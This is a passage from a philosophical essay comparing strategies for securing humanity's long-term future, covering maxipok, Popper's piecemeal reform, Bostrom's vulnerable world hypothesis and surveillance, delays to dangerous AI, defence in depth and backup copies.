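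A defender of Dichotomy could answer that more is at stake if it is true, so people should act as if it were. But comparing stakes between moral theories requires a common scale, and philosophers don't agree on one. Giving a theory more weight because it allows for more value is also dangerous. Suppose you have 10% confidence that the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than ordinary uses, 1% that it is 100,000 times better, and 0.1% that it is ten million times better. These theories contribute 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to the expected value, so the least likely theory has the most influence, and an even less likely one could have more.

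MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much the choice of scale matters with an example that resembles the dispute between depessimisers and optimisers. A safety-focused option has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. All three moral views in the table value extinction at 0 and the best future at 1. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 if value has no upper limit and 0.8 if it has one. The worst future is worth −1, except on the view that limits value above but not below, which puts it at −10,000.

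| Moral view | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on value | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Upper and lower limits | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Giving the three views equal weight produces an average of 0.53 for the safety-focused option and about −333 for the upside-focused one. These averages assume that the difference in value between the best future and extinction is the same on all three views. But the view without limits and the view with only an upper limit seem to measure suffering in the same way, so perhaps the worst future should be equally bad on both. This makes all the values in the first row 10,000 times as large and changes the averages to roughly 170 and 1,670, so the upside-focused option becomes about ten times as good as the safety-focused one. A statistical method that gives each view the same overall variation in value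 puts the two options close together, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the first scale because it depends on the size of the accessible universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the accessible universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the first scale, that discovery should have reduced the weight of the view without limits to less than a billionth of its previous weight, which seems absurd. But they draw no firm conclusion about which scale is right, so the members of a civilisation could agree on every probability and still not know whether to prefer safety.

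### Exceptions to a rule of thumb

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can't be true or false. He says people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi restate maxipok as the claim that, in the most important decisions, any action close to the best overall must also be almost as close to the best at preventing catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt doubts that Bostrom would have accepted such a strong claim, and thinks this version forces MacAskill and Assadi to attribute an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy to their opponents.

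Cotton-Barratt has more sympathy for a weaker form. Most lock-ins that would predictably make the future worse might leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise be, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Suppose a civilisation faces ten possible lock-ins, each with a 1% chance. Eight would each destroy 95% of the future's value, and the other two would each destroy 5%. Taken separately, the eight severe ones account for almost 99% of the expected loss, so following maxipok would miss very little of it.

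Strong World Government is different because the small loss is certain and comes from the safety measure itself. The weaker form of Dichotomy would make such cases less common, but a civilisation that followed maxipok would still need to check for them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest looking beyond existential risk to all events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The world government changes it by four parts in a hundred, well above that threshold. Cotton-Barratt replies that MacAskill and Assadi offer some suggestions but don't show that following them would work better than following maxipok.

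Bostrom had made a related point to Beckstead in 2013, that a principle becomes more likely to be correct as it becomes weaker, until it amounts only to "do what is best", which is useless. A simple rule may also be easier to agree on. One reader of the Forethought article observed that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. For a depessimiser, this is a good reason to keep a rule about catastrophe even if an ideal optimiser could do better without it.

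A reader of *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's short summary of the article, thought the rule's main problem was that nobody knows how to follow it. People could try to reduce the danger from artificial intelligence by slowing its development, or by pressing ahead in the hope that careful developers will make it safe before reckless ones build something dangerous. The reader thought most other discussion was pointless until people knew which to do. But the same uncertainty affects attempts to improve the future in smaller ways, since MacAskill and Assadi also suggest slowing artificial intelligence as one way to give humanity more time to deliberate.

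## Whether disasters are easier to foresee and prevent than good futures are to build

People who can't agree on how value is spread across possible futures can still agree that famine, torture and tyranny are bad. Depessimisers often rely on this agreement, and hold that we know more about what to avoid than about what to seek. But people might recognise a terrible outcome without knowing which actions would prevent it or agreeing on whether another outcome is worse.

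### Concrete evils and distant ideals

Popper paired his moral claim about suffering with a practical argument for fighting evils first. He pointed out in *Utopia and Violence* (1948) that people who suffer from poverty, war or disease can say what is wrong, and others can check what they say and look for a remedy. Nobody has lived in an ideal society, so people know it only from their own dreams and those of poets and prophets. When two such dreams conflict, experience cannot settle which is right. He therefore wanted governments to guarantee a minimum income, build hospitals and fight illiteracy, and to leave the pursuit of happiness to private life.

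He thought that planning an ideal society leads to violence, however kind the planners are. No scientific method can choose between ultimate ends, so rival planners can't always settle their differences by argument, and have to convert or crush each other. Building the society also takes a long time, and ideas change in the meantime. If the goal changes too, earlier steps may turn out to lead the wrong way, but the planners can keep the goal fixed only by silencing critics.

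Silencing critics also keeps the planners ignorant, as Popper had argued in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*. Rebuilding a society inconveniences so many people that the planners must ignore many complaints, and they will ignore justified ones too. A piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time, such as a health insurance scheme or an arbitration court, and can correct a mistake before it does much damage. Engineers can design a whole factory in advance only because they have learned from many small improvements to earlier ones.

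Popper took a similar approach to government. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted people to ask how institutions can prevent bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, rather than who should rule. He valued democracy mainly because voters can remove such rulers without bloodshed, and they don't need to be especially wise to do so.

Popper's contrast between reform and utopian planning combines a difference in aim with a difference in scale.

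| | Small and reversible | Sweeping and hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing an evil | A hospital that treats an infectious disease | Permanent surveillance of everyone to stop engineered plagues |
| Pursuing an ideal | A school that tries a new way of teaching | Rebuilding an entire economy to create a classless society |

Popper mostly contrasts projects like the hospital with projects like the rebuilt economy. But his points about ignored complaints and mistakes that nobody can correct apply equally to permanent surveillance, which is meant to prevent a disaster, and hardly apply to the school. They are better reasons for taking small, reversible steps than for concentrating on evils, and people can also take small steps towards a great future.

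Popper's point about listening to those who suffer favours concentrating on evils, but mainly present ones. Nobody can describe human extinction or a permanent world tyranny from experience, so people have to imagine these disasters, just as they imagine utopias. Popper also insisted that no generation should be sacrificed for the sake of later ones, which makes his views hard to use in arguing that people today should give up a great deal to prevent a disaster in the distant future.

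### Agreement without a shared ideal

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can rank injustices without a theory of perfect justice. Someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí doesn't need to know that the Mona Lisa is the best painting in the world. Sen also doubted that reasonable people would always agree on one ideal. In his example, three children want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no toys, and the third made it. Different theories of justice favour different children, and each theory has some merit. People who disagree about the flute can still agree that slavery is unjust.

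Sen's method supports comparison more than it supports avoiding the worst, since people can use it to compare two good societies as well as two bad ones. It may also be a poor guide to large changes made in many steps. If people choose an improvement at every step, they may end up with a society that is better than any close alternative but worse than one they could reach only by first accepting a decline.

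The political theorist Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear" bases politics on avoiding the worst evil instead of seeking the highest good, as Kaufmann explains in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*. For Shklar, that evil is cruelty and the fear it inspires. Every political system gives some people power over others, which they can abuse, so she wanted a liberal state under the rule of law to restrain them. She regarded avoiding cruelty as only "a first principle", on which people could build. Some critics on the left find her position complacent, but Hall replies in *Complacent and Conservative?* that it can help people think clearly about how to improve the lives of the weak and powerless.

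People can cooperate without sharing an ideal if they agree on what to avoid. A profile of Shklar on the history website Bunk describes this as her wager. Suppose a society has three factions of equal size. Each values its own ideal society at 10, either of the other ideals at 2, and a mixed society that only forbids the worst evils at 5. The mixed society would beat any one ideal in a vote, by two factions to one. Every faction also prefers it to drawing lots for whose ideal to impose, because the lottery is worth only (10 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 4.7. If each faction valued the other ideals at 4, the lottery would be worth 6, and all three would prefer to draw lots. The case for agreeing only on what to forbid is therefore strongest when people would hate to live under each other's ideals.

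A shared list of evils is less useful when preventing one of them makes another more likely. Shklar noted, in an essay on Dissent's website, that people may agree about right and wrong but differ enormously in how they rank the vices. Someone who sees sin as an offence against God will think pride worse than cruelty. Almost everyone wants to avoid both extinction and permanent tyranny. But people who disagree about which is worse will also disagree about whether to risk one to prevent the other, for instance by forming a powerful world government.

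### How campaigns against a disaster can help to cause it

Even people who agree on what to prevent may help cause it. Richard Ngo calls this "pessimization" and describes three ways it can happen.

In direct pessimisation, someone deliberately harms your interests, as when an air force bombs civilians to terrorise a country. A movement that announces what it fears most may be telling its enemies what to threaten.

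In indirect pessimization, your efforts help other people do the opposite of what you want, even if they don't mean to hurt you. Early AI safety campaigners persuaded many people that advanced AI would be powerful and dangerous, but had few practical proposals for reducing the danger. Ngo thinks much of the resulting attention went into founding the laboratories that are now racing to build advanced AI.

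In perverse pessimization, a movement sabotages its own cause. Ngo's example is environmentalists who oppose nuclear power, and often solar and wind projects too. A movement's members may owe their status to the problem they are fighting, so a solution from outside can threaten them.

Depessimisers have particular reason to worry about indirect pessimisation. Warning the public about a new weapon may give someone the idea of building it. Fear also makes the problem harder to notice, because frightened people feel they must do something and avoid thinking about how it could make matters worse.

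Ngo's examples show that campaigns can backfire, but not how often they do. Other people might have founded the AI laboratories a few years later even if nobody had raised the alarm. Ngo also warns against accusing everyone who tries to do something valuable of pessimization. He expects organisations that sabotage themselves to weaken, so healthier ones will tend to overtake them, although waiting for a failing government to collapse can be extremely harmful.

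### Safety measures that may postpone a worse failure

A safety measure that works for a while can also make a later disaster worse. If firefighters put out every small forest fire, dead wood builds up, and a fire that escapes them will be larger. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) apply similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. They present their argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion.

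One argument begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you refuse, she will soon fall and break a few bones. If you give her the chalk, she will climb higher before she falls, and may die. You should therefore refuse, even though chalk is a safety device.

The argument about artificial intelligence has four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. Third, safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be at that first failure. Fourth, we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse. Together, they imply that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't extend to sterilising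 surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety mechanism depends at some point on fallible programmers, regulators or switches. They add that near-perfect safety requires fine control, while even random uses of great power do plenty of damage. If safety and danger grow at the same rate, danger will still sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the more harm it will do.

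Permanent disasters are hard to prevent because safeguards against them must be nearly perfect. A safeguard with a 99% chance of working each year has only about a 37% chance of working for a century. At 99.9% a year, the chance is about 90%. Things can go wrong in many more ways than they can go right, which is one reason to think great futures are hard to build. But it also makes disasters hard to prevent, because the people guarding against them have to keep succeeding.

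Mitigation means limiting the damage after a failure, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues reply that damage is easy to cause but very hard to undo, and that nobody can restore lost lives. Mitigation might also make the time of failure less predictable, which matters if each year of delay adds more damage than the last. For example, if the damage is the square of the number of years before failure, a certain failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. But Cappelen and colleagues grant that handholds fixed to the rock could be an excellent idea, because a falling climber could also grab them to slow her fall.

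Holists accept that safety measures will make the first failure worse, but judge the measures by everything that happens over time. Some argue that people learn more from a serious failure, and others that the technology's benefits outweigh even a final catastrophe. A third group argues that even if catastrophe is coming anyway, people should prevent the smaller disasters before it. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but 2,000 more people will survive overall.

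Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they will make later climbs worse too. They also think it is dangerous to bet on speculative benefits. They accept that you should save the village, but doubt that artificial intelligence is a similar case, because a final catastrophe is not certain. An early disaster might scare people into taking precautions, and technology that seems safe might attract more investment and bring the final disaster closer.

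The conclusion depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose a failure now would do 10 units of damage, and a later one would do 40. If the safety measure gives people a 75% chance of avoiding failure altogether, the expected damage is also 10, and any higher chance makes the measure worthwhile. The case for refusing the chalk also weakens once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her. If extinction is the worst that can happen, postponing it at least gives people more years of life. That is less reassuring to a depessimiser who fears something worse than extinction. The obvious solution for the climber, and perhaps for a civilisation, is to stop climbing, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as one possible response.

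### Whether anyone can tell which acts help

Acts other than safety measures could also have later effects that outweigh their intended ones. *The Cluelessness Objection*, from an online guide to utilitarianism, gives the example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Even an ordinary car journey can change who is later born, as helping a stranger across the road did in Greaves's example.

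Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. In the easier kind, you have no reason to think that, say, a car journey is more likely to lead to a future tyrant than to prevent one, so you can reasonably ignore both possibilities. In the harder kind, there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, strengthening governments might help people stop an engineered plague or help a dictator hold on to power forever.

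This harder kind of uncertainty affects a depessimiser as much as an optimiser. Preventing extinction makes both terrible and good futures more likely, since both require somebody to be alive. Preventing a permanent tyranny can also change the chance of extinction, so anyone unsure whether human survival is good overall may also be unsure whether preventing the tyranny is. People may be very confident that torture is bad without knowing which of two policies will lead to less of it over the next million years.

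Optimistic longtermists, who think reducing the risk of extinction is good for the distant future, reach that view partly through judgment calls. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (Buhler, 2025) uses this term for intuitions that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. Two experts could consider every known argument about extinction and still disagree because they weigh the arguments differently. Buhler asks why anyone should trust such intuitions in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025). Evolution may have favoured people who wanted humanity to survive and multiply, whether or not survival is good for the universe as a whole. If this explains the optimists' intuition, then the intuition is weak evidence about the distant future. Buhler doesn't claim to have shown that evolution explains it, and he adds that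 the argument doesn't support the opposite view, that human survival is bad.

One reader, Cody Fenwick, objected that people can invent an evolutionary story for almost any belief, and saw little reason to accept this one without evidence that people inherit optimism about the distant future. Many people also feel that creating happy lives is morally neutral, which would be surprising if evolution had made everyone want a larger population.

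The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that all reasoning starts from judgments nobody can prove, including the belief that an external world exists. He added that evolution also disposes us to believe pain is bad, and we don't doubt that belief on that account. He therefore thinks people should ask whether a belief stands up to criticism, not where it came from, and on that basis he keeps the judgment that it would be bad if everyone died. Anthony DiGiovanni answered that a claim about total welfare across the universe is extraordinary and should meet a high standard of evidence.

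Chappell is right that a suspicious origin doesn't refute a belief, but we have much more direct evidence that pain is bad than that human survival will lead to less pain or more happiness over billions of years. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* argues that, from a perspective that counts everyone's welfare equally, we may have no reason to choose one strategy over another. It quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine longtermism.

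In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, Magnus Vinding (2022) argues that people can choose well without predicting outcomes. Chess players can't foresee how a game will unfold, but they know not to lose pieces without good reason. Politicians and engineers also have methods that work in many circumstances. Vinding recommends building a movement to reduce suffering, persuading people to care more about suffering, and promoting cooperation. He accepts that uncertainty about strategies grows as aims become broader, but expects it to remain smaller than uncertainty about outcomes.

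The analogy is encouraging, but chess players learned their rules of thumb from huge numbers of finished games. Nobody has observed a civilisation's entire history to see whether cooperation in its early centuries reduced suffering overall. Cooperation seems more promising than most strategies because people with many different aims have reason to want it, but this is weaker evidence than chess players have for their rules.

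Vinding has another answer for people who remain clueless about the far future. Suppose you give 95% of your confidence to a moral view that counts all consequences, and 5% to one that counts only those you can realistically assess. If you can't work out what to do under the first view, you can still act on the second. In one of his illustrative models, nearly all the value people can influence lies within the next 700 years, and in another, within the next 10,000.

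People would still have to choose a time limit, and the choice could change the recommendation. Suppose a policy prevents 10 units of suffering in the next 50 years and causes 30 units in the following 200. The policy looks good with a limit of 50 years but bad with a limit of 250.

Vinding's virtue-based approach avoids this calculation. He thinks a compassionate person who could save either 10 chickens or 1,000 from being boiled alive would save the 1,000, even with no idea how the choice would affect the distant future. This is a good reason to keep helping others under deep uncertainty, but it more clearly supports relieving visible suffering than any plan to prevent a disaster thousands of years from now.

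### What the historical record could show

In his 1940 lecture, Popper claimed that fighting the most urgent evils was the only method of improving society that had ever been really successful, "Russia included". He offered no count of successes and failures, and Soviet history shows how hard such a count would be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal reform when he wrote his main political works. Stalin's collectivisation of farming, which led to some 10 million deaths, now looks like a clear example of utopian planning. If people call a project utopian only after it fails, piecemeal reform will always seem to have the better record.

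A systematic comparison of projects to prevent or end harms with projects to build a better society would be more useful than further examples, but none seems to exist. Researchers would have to classify projects by aim, scale and reversibility before looking at the results, then compare how often they succeeded and how often they did serious harm. Comparing small reforms with revolutions would mix differences in aim with differences in scale, as Popper did. Many projects would also be hard to classify by aim. The abolition of slavery, for example, both ended an evil and brought a free society closer.

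Successful prevention is often hard to recognise. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 may be due to good policy, good luck or both. The eradication of smallpox is a clearer success because the disease had killed people for centuries before it disappeared. To test whether disasters are easier to foresee, researchers could ask people to predict equally large changes for the better and for the worse, and check whether they predicted the bad ones more accurately.

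Even an excellent record of preventing disasters would be limited evidence that people can prevent the ones longtermists fear most. Doctors learned to fight smallpox from outbreaks that people survived, and Popper's case for piecemeal reform also relies on learning from mistakes. Nobody can learn from human extinction, and people living under a permanent tyranny might understand their mistake but be unable to correct it.

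## What each aim recommends for civilisation's safety strategies

People who want to secure an acceptable future will judge safeguards by how much they raise the chance of one. Those whose priority is preventing the worst futures will judge them by their effect on the risk of extreme suffering. Cautious people will distrust any safeguard that depends on a single forecast or can't be undone, and people who aim at a great future will also count the potential that each safeguard gives up. Many safeguards satisfy all four groups, but some reduce one danger by increasing another.

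### Surveillance and world government

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are harmful ones or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but people can't uninvent a technology.

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make it extremely likely that civilisation will be devastated, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so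 badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In his main illustration, Bostrom imagines that physics allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. Governments could also confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would be trying.

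A technology could also devastate civilisation in other ways, and they call for different remedies.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states have strong reasons to strike first | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out | Global governance |
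| Many people each do a little damage, and it adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Global governance |
| A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that starts a chain reaction and destroys the planet | More study before use, if nobody else rushes ahead |

Changing people's motives would do little about the first of these dangers. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many people it would take to cause it. Suppose 100,000 people are willing, and the number needed could be anywhere from 1 to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number willing then helps only if more than 50,000 are needed, and the chance of that is about 6%.

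Bostrom's more general remedy is to watch everyone. In a scenario called the "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Computers interpret the recordings in real time and alert an officer to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. A country that refused to take part could become a base for attackers, so the system would also need effective global governance.

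Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". A civilisation might build the system in advance and leave it switched off until a threat appeared, since construction would take years and the warning might come only hours ahead. But a later government could then switch it on for its own purposes. Bostrom replies that a careful project in calm times might prevent a frightened government from starting a more dangerous one in a crisis.

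Another protection is to divide control, so that nobody can use the system unless several independent parties agree. If each of three parties has a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse, all three will agree only 0.1% of the time. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, there is a 14% chance that at least one will block a necessary search. A ruler who could replace all three parties would get round the protection.

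Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half its economic output for over a decade. Humanity might recover from that, so preventing devastation is only part of securing the long-term future. In a hypothetical case, surveillance removes a 10% chance of devastation but adds a 3% chance of permanent tyranny. If one devastation in five would lead to extinction, surveillance prevents two percentage points of extinction risk and adds three of tyranny. Someone who compares strategies by the chance of an acceptable long-term future would therefore reject it, while someone who finds devastation itself unacceptable would approve it.

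Even a small risk of tyranny could be decisive for someone who fears the worst futures most. If an acceptable future is worth 20, an empty one 0 and a tyranny −100, cutting extinction risk by two percentage points adds 0.4 to the expected value. Raising the risk of tyranny by a third of a percentage point would cancel that gain. An optimiser would also count the freedom and diversity that people might lose even without a tyranny, as in the Strong World Government example.

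Bostrom does not judge whether surveillance and world government would be desirable overall, but suggests it may be prudent to begin with partial measures. Governments could track dangerous materials, run background checks on staff in certain laboratories, and let only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These measures would miss many black balls, but they would be reversible, and none of the four aims gives much reason to oppose them.

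### Delaying a dangerous technology

People could also delay inventing technologies they don't know how to control. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic, and would do so much harm that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. The alternative is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, better laser methods for enriching uranium would make nuclear power slightly cheaper but could make bombs much easier to build, so Bostrom advises scientists not to work on them. Better monitoring of disease outbreaks is mostly protective.

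An American bomb test in 1954 shows the value of more study. Scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release 6 megatons of energy, and at most 8, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they were right.

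Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance of ending all life, and that ten more years of work would have settled the question. By the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*, losing ten years out of a billion is about as bad as a one-in-100-million risk of losing everything. Removing a 1% risk would therefore be a million times as valuable as avoiding the delay.

But the leaders of the bomb project also feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead despite the danger. Suppose a careful developer's technology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe today. Ten years of research would reduce this to 5%, but other dangers would add a percentage point in the meantime. If a reckless rival goes ahead during those years, the risk is 30%. With a probability c that all rivals wait, the total risk after a delay is

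6c + 30(1 − c) per cent.

The delay brings the risk below 10% only if c, the chance that rivals wait, is above about 83%. If c is 90%, the delay reduces the risk to 8.4%, but if c is 70%, it raises the risk to 13.2%. An agreement that countries can check may therefore matter more than a longer delay by one developer.

Waiting is also harmful if the world is losing a great deal of value in the meantime, a possibility Bostrom calls the "bleeding world hypothesis". The hypothesis could be true for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, who are dying of old age, or about present suffering that better technology could end. Such a person might still want to delay a technology that could make suffering permanent, but would ask for stronger evidence of the danger than someone who thinks mainly about the next billion years.

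*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous AI models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, is the first to deal directly with the pace of development. It would allow CAISI, a federal centre for AI standards and testing, to make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given how fast AI is advancing.

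Limits of this kind are easier to reconcile with all four aims than a permanent ban is. They would give people time to study new systems, and a later government could relax them. But an American law alone can't slow developers in other countries, so its effect on total risk depends partly on whether those developers slow down too. The 18-month wait could also encourage companies to make their most dangerous advances before the limits apply.

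An optimiser would worry that a pause might become permanent. If there is a 2% chance of that, and a permanent pause would leave humanity with a future worth 20 instead of 100, the pause lowers expected value by 1.6 points. Someone who would be content with a future worth 20 would not count this as a loss.

People who want to prevent extreme suffering would ask which failures the extra time would prevent. *The case for suffering focused AI governance* notes that concerns such as national security, bioweapons and existential risk often motivate existing proposals, and asks whether they are also good ways to reduce suffering. A government might thoroughly test a model for its ability to help terrorists without checking whether people could use it to create digital minds that suffer.

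### Defence in depth

A delay may end too soon, and surveillance may miss an attacker, so a civilisation shouldn't rely on one safeguard. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows humanity to survive a global catastrophe and recover. Extinction happens only if all three fail, so its probability is

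p = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. If these chances are 10%, 50% and 20%, the risk of extinction is 1%.

Halving any of the three reduces the risk to 0.5%. Subtracting five percentage points reduces it to 0.5% if they come off c, 0.9% if off g, and 0.75% if off e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which chance of failure people can halve most often with the money available.

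It is usually best to spend something on each layer, because the easiest improvements come first. If the first million dollars spent on any layer halves its chance of failure, and the second million removes only a quarter of what is left, spending both on prevention reduces the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.375%. Spending one million on prevention and one on response reduces it to 0.25%. Large asteroids are an exception, because the damage is almost certain to be global once one has hit the Earth. For them, it makes more sense to work on deflection and securing food supplies.

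The formula allows for connections between the layers, because g and e are the chances of failure given that the previous layers have failed. But a single event can weaken all three layers. A regional war might make countries less willing to cooperate and raise the chances of failure to 20%, 75% and 40%. None of these chances has more than doubled, but the risk of extinction is six times as high, at 6%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example from aviation. After a terrorist attack at one airport, planes diverted to another and crowded it so badly that they could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two planes collided on the runway, in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

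Halving any layer's chance of failure halves the risk of extinction, but the effect on a surviving civilisation depends on the layer. With the original figures, there is a 5% chance of a global catastrophe, and humanity survives it four times out of five. Suppose the future of an undamaged civilisation is worth 100 and the future of a rebuilt one is worth 50. The expected loss is then 3, made up of 1 from extinction and 2 from the damage to survivors. Halving the chance that prevention or response fails reduces the loss to 1.5. Halving the chance that resilience fails reduces it only to 2.75, because humanity is then more likely to survive a catastrophe but have to rebuild.

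An optimiser who accepts these numbers would concentrate on prevention and response. Someone who wants an acceptable future, and counts a rebuilt civilisation as one, gains half a percentage point from prevention, response or resilience. Someone who fears that survivors would build a crueller society, as Althaus and Gloor do, might think that more resilience makes the future worse. A cautious person may value resilience most because it requires the least foresight. Stored food could help after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, even if nobody expected it.

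Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only extinction, but a permanent world tyranny also has to get past several barriers. Somebody has to seize power in one place, extend it to the whole world and then keep it permanently. If the chances of these steps are 10%, 20% and 50%, the risk of permanent tyranny is 1%. If the risk of extinction is also 1%, the two risks total 2%. A surveillance system that halves the chance of a catastrophe getting past prevention, but guarantees that any world tyranny will last, would reduce the risk of extinction to 0.5% and raise the risk of permanent tyranny to 2%. The total would rise to 2.5%.

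### Backups and refuges

Resilience depends on somebody surviving somewhere. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculate how many copies of something would give it a chance of lasting for ever. If each of n copies independently has a probability p of failing in a given period, all of them fail with probability pⁿ. With three copies that each have a 10% chance of failing, this is 0.1%.

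Three copies are not enough forever, even if people replace each one that fails, because a 0.1% risk in every period makes eventual failure certain. The number of copies has to keep growing, but it can grow very slowly.

If there are N(t) copies in period t, the chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − p^N(1)) × (1 − p^N(2)) × (1 − p^N(3)) × …

As long as failure is never certain in any one period, this product is greater than zero when the chances of failure, p^N(t), have a finite sum. Let the number of copies grow logarithmically, with N(t) = logₐ t. Then

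p^N(t) = p^(logₐ t) = t^(logₐ p) = 1/tᵇ, where b = logₐ(1/p).

The sum of 1/tᵇ over all periods is finite if b is greater than 1, which requires a to be less than 1/p. If a is larger, copies accumulate too slowly and eventual failure is certain.

With a 10% chance of failure, it is enough to add two copies each time the age of the project increases tenfold. That means two copies in period 10, four in period 100, six in period 1,000 and only 12 in period one million. The chance of losing every copy in period t is then 1/t², and the chance of surviving from period 10 onwards is

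(1 − 1/10²) × (1 − 1/11²) × (1 − 1/12²) × … = 9/10.

Adding only one copy for each tenfold increase would make the chance of total failure 1/t. The chance of surviving from period 10 to a later period T would be 9/T, which falls towards zero as T grows. For simplicity, both calculations allow fractional copies.

These results apply to anything that survives as long as one working copy does, which could include a civilisation with several self-sufficient settlements. But settlements are harder to replace than computer files. If there were 12 settlements, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given period, people would have to rebuild slightly more than one per period on average, and finish before the next round of losses.

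Independence is even harder to achieve. If half of the copies always share the same fate, six copies are only as safe as four independent ones, because the three linked copies count as one. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger to come from risks that affect every copy at once. Suppose each period also brings a 0.01% chance of an event that destroys them all. Going from one copy to four reduces the total risk from about 10% to 0.02%, but going from four to eight only reduces it to just over 0.01%. After four copies, people would do better to work on the shared danger.

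Refuges on Earth would help against a disease spread by people, since it might not reach an isolated community. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a proposal for self-sufficient, permanently occupied underground shelters. They also cite Nick Beckstead's objection that more shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of that protection. Humanity would need settlements beyond Earth to survive a gamma-ray burst that struck the entire planet. Even those settlements might not survive an enemy that set out to find everyone.

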